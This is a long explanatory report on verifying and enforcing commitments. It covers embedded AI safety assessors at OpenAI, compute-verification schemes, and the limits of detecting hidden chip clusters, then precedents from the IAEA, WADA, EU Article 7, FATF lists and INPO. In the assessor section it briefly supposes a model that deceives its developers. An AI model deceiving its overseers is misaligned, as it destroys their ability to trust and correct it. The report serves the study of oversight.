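| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and finding faults by examining models' inner workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

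Two of the assessors have disclosed whether they are paid. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for compute and provides equipment and workspace, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Goodfire's independence is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI blogger thezvi thought its role looked a lot like contract work, but he also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

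OpenAI controls much of the evidence. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access. It can withhold material from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

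In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors may ask to meet other employees. Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

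The November terms make one important improvement on July's by letting assessors tell the public about the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hear disputes about access and redactions.

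For enforcement, the choice of subjects matters more than the missing Slack messages. As thezvi pointed out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a model deceives its developers without learning whether anyone broke a commitment. The pilots are also short, whereas *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

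Insiders could fill some of these gaps, but they risk being fired. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they may discourage others from talking to assessors. All three have since criticised the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

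### Checking limits on compute

Governments that distrust each other would want evidence that depends less on a company's consent. Most proposals begin with compute, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and very few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them.

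*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two states might check each other. Each state would first declare its AI chips in a registry. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips would enter the registry at the factory. Inspections like these could start immediately if states allowed them. A less intrusive option is to locate a chip by having it answer signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so its designers would have to protect that key from theft.

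Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. A data centre would therefore log every job and show that it had too little chip time left over for a forbidden one. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors confirm that 6.9 million were used for permitted work. If a forbidden training run needs 2 million chip-hours, the remaining 300,000 are too few, but seven months of such gaps would add up to 2.1 million. Inspectors therefore have to track the running total, as they do with plutonium.

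Inspectors could test the log by repeating a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. Another idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links, with external links just fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow to join other groups efficiently in a large training run.

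Most of these methods need years of development. Scher and Thiergart believe that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for the missing technology, and they also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective. Verification would then depend mainly on how much access governments are willing to give.

### The enforcement breaking point

All of this works only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the problem into three tasks: stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from reaching unknown facilities, and finding chips that are already hidden. It then examines what happens as the compute needed for a breach falls, which is likely because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations. The paper defines a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the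 compute threshold at which the policy stops working.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as computing facilities shrink, inspectors will first lose the ability to find hidden chips. They can monitor known chips in a facility of any size, and chip factories will probably remain few and conspicuous for some years. But a smaller hidden facility is harder to tell from other buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. With 1,000, its cooling units resemble those on a hospital or hotel. With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container.

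Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, though the result fits the reasoning about cooling. Active concealment makes detection harder, and they conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Ownership records help, but they are incomplete. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which would still fill a hundred facilities of 10,000 chips each. Less is known about where the chips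 are. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites.

Whether such gaps matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed size, from 10²⁴ operations in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the most lenient. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, a hidden facility with 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach the highest limit but only three days to reach the lowest. A facility with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the lowest limit in a month. The proposal with that limit would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which are far too small for a satellite to detect.

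As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. On the other hand, Koopmanschap and Barten assume that members would tolerate the inspections, and they leave out ordinary consumer chips. They also note that inspectors who could track every new chip would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would be far more reliable while a breach still required tens of thousands of chips than after the number had fallen to a few hundred.

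## Deciding that a member is in breach

Evidence of a breach has no consequences until someone with the authority to rule on it declares the member in breach. Inspectors rarely have that authority. In most bodies it belongs to the other members, who may be allies, customers or competitors of the accused. The voting rule sets how many of them must agree.

### Who can block a finding

| Decision rule | Who can block a finding | Example |
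|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member, including the accused | Adopting trade rulings under GATT, before 1995 |
| Unanimity without the accused | Any one of the other members | EU leaders finding a serious and persistent breach of EU values |
| Four-fifths of the other members | Six of the 26 other states | EU ministers finding a clear risk of such a breach |
| Majority of votes cast | Half of those who vote | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
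| Nine of 15 votes, with vetoes | Any of five permanent members, or any seven members | The UN Security Council |
| Independent tribunal | No member | The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) |

The voting rule can matter more than the evidence. In September 2026, the IAEA's 35-member Board voted on whether to report Iran to the Security Council. Twenty-three states voted in favour, three voted against, eight abstained and one could not vote because it owed dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Abstentions did not count, so the resolution passed easily with 23 of 26 votes. If it had needed the support of four-fifths of all members, or 28 votes, the abstentions would have defeated it. If the rule had been unanimity, Niger's vote against the resolution would have been enough to block it.

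A majority rule lets members convict an unpopular colleague on thin evidence. The danger is greater in a small body of competitors. Suppose four AI developers share a commitment and one is accused of breaking it. Two of the other three could convict it, and both might win customers as a result. If all three had to agree, a single business partner of the accused could protect it.

### The IAEA and the Security Council

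IAEA inspectors report suspected breaches to the agency's Director General, who passes them to the Board. The Board decides by simple majority whether a state is in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement. It can then call on the state to correct the breach and report it to the Security Council. The IAEA can cut off its own technical help to the state or suspend its rights as a member, but only the Security Council can oblige every country to impose sanctions, and any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto them.

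North Korea was the first hard test of this arrangement. After refusing the special inspection in 1993, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China, which voted against, did not want sanctions. In May the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and, in 1994, agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

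That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003, and a month later the Board reported it to the Security Council again, with no votes against. The Council took no action in response, and imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. The Board took only weeks to reach each finding, but those sanctions came more than thirteen years after the first one.

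Iran's first case went differently. The Board found it in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China had the same vetoes then as now but let the sanctions through, so a veto protects a member only if its holder chooses to use it.

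On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Inspectors had spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran had not explained them. Iran responded to the finding by announcing another enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, so nobody can know what the finding would have achieved by itself.

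The UN sanctions returned that September through a process that no permanent member could block with a veto. World powers had suspended them under a 2015 nuclear deal, and the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal included a mechanism called snapback. Any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council of serious non-performance by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

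Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in breach of the nuclear deal. A resolution to continue sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also got four. The sanctions resumed on 28 September. Russia and China say the procedure was invalid and that they have no duty to apply the sanctions. Their refusal limits the sanctions' effect, since China buys most of Iran's oil.

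Reporting Iran to the Security Council after the June 2025 finding required a second resolution, as Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and Western governments held back at first. In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand again that Iran account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors, but the resolution left out a referral that Western officials had discussed, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. The Board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding.

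Iran has conceded little since. Its ambassador said that American and Israeli attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said later in September that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association thinks the Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral. The Council also has less to add, since most Western governments consider the earlier UN sanctions already back in force.

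### Russia and the Moscow laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) lets an outside tribunal decide disputed cases. Governments and sports organisations each make up half of its own governing bodies, and it oversees a code whose signatories include sports federations and national anti-doping agencies. Until 2018, WADA could declare a signatory non-compliant but had to leave the consequences to others. In 2016 it recommended barring Russia from the Rio Olympics over state-sponsored doping. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) left the decision to each sport's federation, which led to a partial ban that kept out more than 100 Russian athletes.

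New rules took effect in April 2018 and set out a fixed sequence:

1. WADA's staff check the signatory, list what it must correct and set deadlines.
2. If it misses them, an independent Compliance Review Committee recommends a charge, a penalty and conditions for reinstatement.
3. WADA's Executive Committee decides whether to bring the charge.
4. The signatory has 21 days to object. If it does not, the charge and penalty become final. If it does, CAS decides.

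In the Russian case, WADA had obtained a copy of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's records from a whistleblower. In September 2018 it reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that Russia hand over the original records by the end of the year. The data arrived slightly late, in January 2019. Investigators compared the two versions and found that someone had deleted or altered hundreds of suspicious test results, some of them in the weeks before the handover. Someone had also planted false messages to suggest that the laboratory's former director, by then an important witness against Russia, had extorted money from athletes.

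In December 2019 the Executive Committee unanimously proposed a four-year penalty. RUSADA objected, although its director accepted that the data had been tampered with. He blamed the Russian authorities, who controlled the laboratory's records. RUSADA's founders dismissed him in August 2020.

On 17 December 2020, the three CAS arbitrators agreed that the Russian authorities had manipulated the data, but they cut the penalty to two years. Russia lost the right to host major events, and its athletes had to compete as neutrals, without their flag or anthem, at events such as the Olympics, according to Drug Free Sport NZ's *Russian anti-doping sanctions expire despite ongoing non-compliance*. The arbitrators said they considered proportionality and the need to encourage young Russians to take part in clean sport. Travis Tygart, head of the American anti-doping agency USADA, called the result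 "weak, watered-down".

The cut mattered because a four-year penalty from the same date would have covered the 2024 Paris Olympics as well as the Tokyo and Beijing Games. Even in Tokyo, the penalty had little effect on Russia's results, as its athletes competed under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee and won 71 medals.

The right to a hearing also meant that no penalty applied to Russia during the year between the proposal and the ruling. If the pandemic had not postponed the Tokyo Games from 2020 to 2021, Russia might have competed there under its own flag, unless CAS had sped up the case.

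A second dispute lasted much longer. A remote audit in September 2022 found that Russia's sports law did not meet the code. LawInSport's *WADA update on the compliance status of the Russian Anti-Doping Agency* reports that a year later, on the Compliance Review Committee's recommendation, WADA's Executive Committee alleged a breach and proposed new consequences. RUSADA objected, and WADA said the new consequences would therefore not apply until CAS ruled, according to the Manila Bulletin's *WADA will have CAS decide Russia anti-doping case* (2023). CAS registered the case in November 2023. Russia amended the law in June 2026, nearly three years after WADA made the allegation, and its sports minister said WADA had accepted that only the legal costs remained in dispute, according to Kommersant's *Спор WADA и РУСАДА завершится после урегулирования вопроса судебных расходов*.

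RUSADA remains non-compliant. The first penalty expired in December 2022, but reinstatement still requires an audit in Moscow. CNA's *Doping-Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains 'very limited', WADA chief says* reports that on 26 November 2026 WADA's president, Witold Banka, said he could not tell when experts could go, because drones were landing there. The finding now has less effect on Russia, because the IOC provisionally lifted a separate suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee in July and several federations let Russians compete. The laboratory's records can still lead to penalties for individual athletes. On 27 November, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* announced penalties for four Russians based partly on those records.

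### Article 7 of the EU Treaty

Members of the European Union have promised to respect democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The EU's court can fine a state for breaking particular EU laws, but Article 7 of the EU Treaty covers governments that abandon these values more generally. The European Parliament, the European Commission (the EU's executive) or a third of the member states can start the Article 7 procedure.

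The Council, where national ministers meet, can then find a "clear risk of a serious breach" if four-fifths of the states agree and Parliament consents. The national leaders must agree unanimously to find that a serious and persistent breach exists. After that, ministers can suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by a weighted majority. The accused state has no vote on any of these decisions.

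The Commission began a case against Poland in December 2017, mainly because the government had taken political control of the courts. Parliament began one against Hungary in September 2018 over its courts, corruption, media freedom and minority rights. Barring the accused state from voting did not help much once two states were accused, because each could vote to protect the other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promised to block sanctions against Poland, and Poland's government offered to do the same for Hungary. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele proposed combining the cases so that neither state could vote on the other's. The treaty bars only "the Member State in question" from voting, and the EU never tested whether that phrase could cover both states.

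Neither Article 7 case got as far as a unanimous vote, although the mutual veto became the usual explanation for the procedure's failure. Ministers held repeated hearings on Hungary but never voted, because they lacked even the four-fifths majority needed to find a risk, as Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt* reports. At least six other governments must therefore have been unwilling. Some may have seen no point in a vote that would lead to a veto, and others may have worried about facing the procedure next. Lowering the threshold for the final decision alone would probably not have been enough.

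The Commission closed Poland's case in May 2024, after an election had brought in a coalition led by Donald Tusk and the new government had begun to restore judicial independence. In Hungary, Orbán was voted out in April 2026. By November his successor, Péter Magyar, had changed more than 100 laws to restore the courts' independence and fight corruption, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*.

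Hungary's procedure was still open when Parliament debated it on 24 November 2026. A vote could come in December, although Tineke Strik, the Dutch member responsible for the file, expected her report only in early 2027. LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) calculates that closure would need 480 votes if all 719 members voted. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which includes Magyar's party, has 184 seats. Parties further right have nearly 200 and have always opposed the procedure. Together, these parties would still need about 100 more votes. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that social democrats, Greens and the Left were cautious in the debate, while the liberal Sophie Wilmès suggested reconsidering the case without giving Hungary "a blank cheque".

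Parliament has no fixed test for deciding when Hungary has done enough. One of Strik's criteria is the repeal of a law that restricts children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition, but Magyar's government has not promised to repeal it. The EPP already says that Hungary no longer breaches EU values. Népszava contrasts this purely political process with the specific conditions attached to the EU money that Hungary is trying to recover.

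### Separating investigator, prosecutor and judge

National legal systems usually have different people investigate, prosecute and judge a case, because a judge who gathered the evidence has a reason to defend it, and one who brought the charge has a reason to want a conviction. International bodies often have professional investigators but leave the verdict to members with interests of their own.

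The European Parliament's treatment of Hungary shows how party ties can complicate judgments about a breach. Orbán's party belonged to the European People's Party (EPP) until 2021, and the Hungarian social democrat Klára Dobrev accuses the EPP of ignoring the problem for more than ten years. The EPP now wants to close the case against Hungary, whose government is led by one of the EPP's own members. It may be right about the reforms, but its opinion carries less weight because it has a stake in the outcome.

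The IAEA's Board has also been inconsistent. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had disclosed the work itself and cooperated with inspectors, so leniency was defensible. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections at the time, later criticised the Board for letting politics influence such decisions. The accused can also dismiss a verdict more easily when other members deliver it, as Iran's ambassador did by calling the 2026 referral a "political tool".

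An independent tribunal can protect a member from the majority as well as find it in breach. In January 2026 the Council of the International Ice Hockey Federation kept Russian teams out of its competitions, citing safety and security. The federation's own disciplinary board annulled the decision in May, and the Council made it again in June. On 30 October, the Court of Arbitration for Sport ordered the federation to admit the teams because the federation lacked sufficient evidence (CAS, 2026). The dispute was about safety rather than a breach, but a body that must defend any decision before outsiders has a reason to collect proper evidence first.

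Tribunals raise questions of independence as well. In WADA cases each side nominates an arbitrator, and those two choose a president from a special list. CAS does not have to disclose how it compiles the list. The CAS arbitrators in *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020) held that this was compatible with the right to a fair hearing, though they were ruling on how their own court forms its panels.

The main objection to independent judges is that members may refuse to accept them. Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that states prefer judges they can influence, and that they ignore or abandon tribunals whose rulings conflict too much with their interests. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year that Posner and Yoo had misread the record. They argued that governments create independent courts to make their promises believable,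 and keep some control through appointments and limits on what the courts may decide.

What states have done supports both sides. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept in advance that the International Court of Justice may decide their disputes, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s after the court agreed to hear a case Nicaragua had brought against it. The United States also shut down the WTO's appeals court in 2019 by blocking new judges. But nearly every Olympic sport and country has accepted CAS as the judge of WADA's charges, because signing the code is a condition of taking part in the Olympics. A body can more easily insist on an independent judge when it controls something its members badly want.

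Bodies without that advantage can still let their members make the final decision but change what happens when they disagree. Since 1995, a WTO ruling has stood unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. Snapback reversed the default in the same way, and Iran accepted it in 2015 because it wanted the sanctions lifted. Members have to agree to such a rule before a breach, because once a member is accused, it and its allies have good reason to refuse.

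## Public ratings and blacklists

A finding of breach can cost a member money even if the body imposes no penalty. Banks, insurers, other companies and regulators may use the finding when they decide whom to deal with and on what terms. They have less reason to hesitate than members that would have to pay for a sanction themselves, since a bank, for example, protects itself by dropping a risky customer.

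The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) depends heavily on this kind of pressure. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to apply its standards, which are not a treaty. It can't fine any of them. Instead it publishes a grey list of countries with serious weaknesses that they have promised to fix, and a blacklist of countries it wants others to treat as high-risk.

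### From evaluation to delisting

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the first stage, a mutual evaluation by experts from other countries. About five of them, including specialists in law, finance and policing, visit for roughly ten working days. The country has to show that its laws meet FATF's standards and that they work in practice. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the report at their plenary meeting. The members control the final wording, so a country has reason to lobby other governments as well as answer the experts.

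A country with poor evaluation results may enter a review. Under the criteria for its latest round of evaluations, FATF (2024) prioritizes its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion. The least developed countries enter a review only if FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and they may get two years to improve before any listing.

If the weaknesses remain, the country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and goes on the grey list. FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024, with a plan covering bank supervision, information-sharing and investigations. In June 2026 it judged the plan substantially complete, and assessors then visited to check that the reforms were in use and likely to last. Côte d'Ivoire left the list on 30 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

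FATF can move a country that misses its deadlines to the blacklist, as it did with Myanmar in October 2022. The table shows both lists after the October 2026 plenary, which removed four countries and added none. The table's sources are FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

| List | Countries and territories | What FATF asks of others |
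|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Extra checks, plus measures such as limits on financial business |
| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | 18, including Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Iraq, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen | Take the weaknesses into account, with no blanket duty to make extra checks |

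Myanmar and Vietnam have until February 2027 to show progress. FATF has threatened Myanmar with countermeasures and told Vietnam that it will "consider next steps".

### Why banks react to a list

Suppose a New York bank runs an account that lets a small country's bank send and receive dollars for its customers. The account earns the New York bank $200,000 a year, and checking the payments costs it $150,000. If FATF grey-lists the country and this raises the cost of checks to $220,000, the account loses money and the New York bank may close it, although FATF never asked it to. Exporters and families who receive money from abroad then have to find another route, which may cost more.

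The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works when the body is a credible judge and the countries it monitors compete for capital. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks keep country-risk ratings in automated compliance systems and update them when FATF publishes its lists. A new rating can trigger closer checks, lower limits or the suspension of an account. The European Union also requires banks to make extra checks for countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows FATF's.

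### How much money a listed country loses

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold (2021). They assembled quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing. Because of gaps in the data, the main analysis covers 81 countries, including 28 that FATF had grey-listed.

Capital flows depend on interest rates, exchange rates, growth and much else, so choosing what to hold constant was difficult. Kida and Paetzold began with 2,842 candidate variables and used lasso, a statistical technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicted capital flows and again to find what predicted a listing, then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

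Capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP on average (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%) from three quarters before a listing was announced to three quarters after. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, that is about $1.9 billion less per quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6% of quarterly GDP.

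The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Listings made up only 0.7% of the observations, and using shorter or longer periods gave estimates from 4.8% to 8.2%. A country that is about to be listed may also have problems that the variables don't measure. Kida and Paetzold found that money had begun to leave countries some quarters before the announcement, which could mean that local investors saw the listing coming or were worried about something else.

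Other researchers have found effects ranging from almost none to large. Robert Kudrle studied tax havens in 2009, and Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki counted payments over the SWIFT bank-messaging network in 2016. The studies in the table measure different things, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Study | Coverage | Estimated effect of grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
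| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Collin and colleagues | Countries on the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows 15–16% lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
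| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, 2000–2024 | Banking and capital inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The newest estimate is that the same $100 billion economy would lose $325 million to $650 million a quarter, at most a third of the earlier figure. To separate the effect of the list from earlier trends, Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change when the list was published, and found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows came back after delisting, probably because banks are quicker to close an account than to reopen one.

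The meaning of a listing may have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that listing was most strongly linked to economic harm from 2008 to 2015, and that it was later linked to some economic gains. From February 2016, FATF added only countries that had committed to an action plan, so investors could read a listing partly as a promise of reform. The study also notes that these correlations do not prove that listing had an effect.

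Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, go further and doubt that markets explain FATF's influence at all. Governments may reform to avoid embarrassment, because richer governments press them to, or because they fear a loss of capital that turns out to be small. That fear is enough to prompt reform, though it might fade if governments learned that little money had left.

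### Better laws and what they leave out

Listing seems to change laws. Morse found that listed countries were more likely than unlisted countries to criminalize terrorist financing as FATF's standards require. This is her strongest evidence, because statutes are easy to date and compare. However, a country can pass a statute long before it has prosecutors who can use it.

Critics say that lists produce compliance only on paper. FATF now grades whether a country's system works as well as whether its laws are complete, and the poorest countries do badly. Its president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Monaco, which left the grey list that month, created an offence of "presumed"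 money laundering to make prosecution easier. Its authorities count 28 convictions in 2025, up from three in 2021, Sky News Arabia's *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال* reports. But the rise in convictions doesn't establish that laundering has fallen, and nobody can measure laundering well.

A listing also does heavy harm to people who have no part in money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that inflows did not fully recover after a country had fixed the problem. FATF's response is the new criteria for review, which it expects to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round.

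Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, wants higher standards for rich financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows" (RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024). An experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014) supports him. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies, asking for one with a hidden owner. Firms in tax havens, long the targets of blacklists, insisted on proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Pressure seems to have changed the havens' practices as well as their laws, while countries influential enough to avoid a list had done less. FATF adopted its latest evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish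 it in December.

Governments also lobby for their partners. Before the October plenary, Japan was pushing to get Myanmar off the blacklist because that would make business there easier, according to *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026). Japan failed this time, and FATF's statement on Myanmar became harsher. But banks would learn less about risk from a rating that changed for such reasons, and they might stop using it.

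### Nuclear utilities that grade each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt every American nuclear utility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, stopped issuing licences for a time and ordered expensive changes at plants that had no part in the accident. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect all their plants. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the idea that an accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry.

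INPO sends a team, including engineers on loan from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team watches the staff at work for a couple of weeks and reports to the utility's chief executive. INPO also grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the report or the grade.

Rees describes how the grades gained force at an annual meeting of chief executives. In a closed session, INPO's president showed them each plant's name and grade. Executives with good plants received congratulations, while those with bad ones had to face colleagues whose criticism was harder to dismiss than an outsider's, because they understood the business and their own companies were at risk.

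Employees talk more freely when their words won't appear in a newspaper, but secrecy also keeps people who live near a plant from learning its grade. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for the INPO reports in its files, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to keep them confidential.

### Insurance as leverage

Insurers can act on a grade without making it public. American utilities jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying electricity elsewhere during a long shutdown. NEIL requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

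The higher premium is probably the lesser threat. If a plant paid $4 million a year, a 10% surcharge would cost it $400,000, less than a large reactor can earn in a day. Losing coverage would be far worse, because the NRC requires plants to have property insurance. A utility would therefore find it hard to leave INPO, even though membership is nominally voluntary.

Utilities are also liable for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, if the claims from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. A chief executive who ignores a competitor's sloppy plant is therefore risking his own company's money.

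### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, tested INPO's power over an unresponsive member. INPO's December 1985 evaluation found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local watchdog group. Some operators were reading unauthorised material on duty. In January INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and that staff performance would not improve until the chairman himself acted.

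Peach Bottom did not improve enough. On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric drew up a recovery plan, which INPO judged inadequate. Early in 1988 INPO gave the company's directors a report that called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The report became public, the company's president resigned on 3 February, and the chairman retired soon afterwards. The reactors restarted in 1989 under new management.

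Private criticism had failed for more than a year before the shutdown. By the time INPO reached the board, the directors were paying for replacement power every day and needed the regulator's permission to restart. INPO could tell them, with an authority few outsiders had, that their senior managers were the problem. Rees concluded that the NRC's power in the background was essential to INPO's influence, and the Peach Bottom case supports his conclusion.

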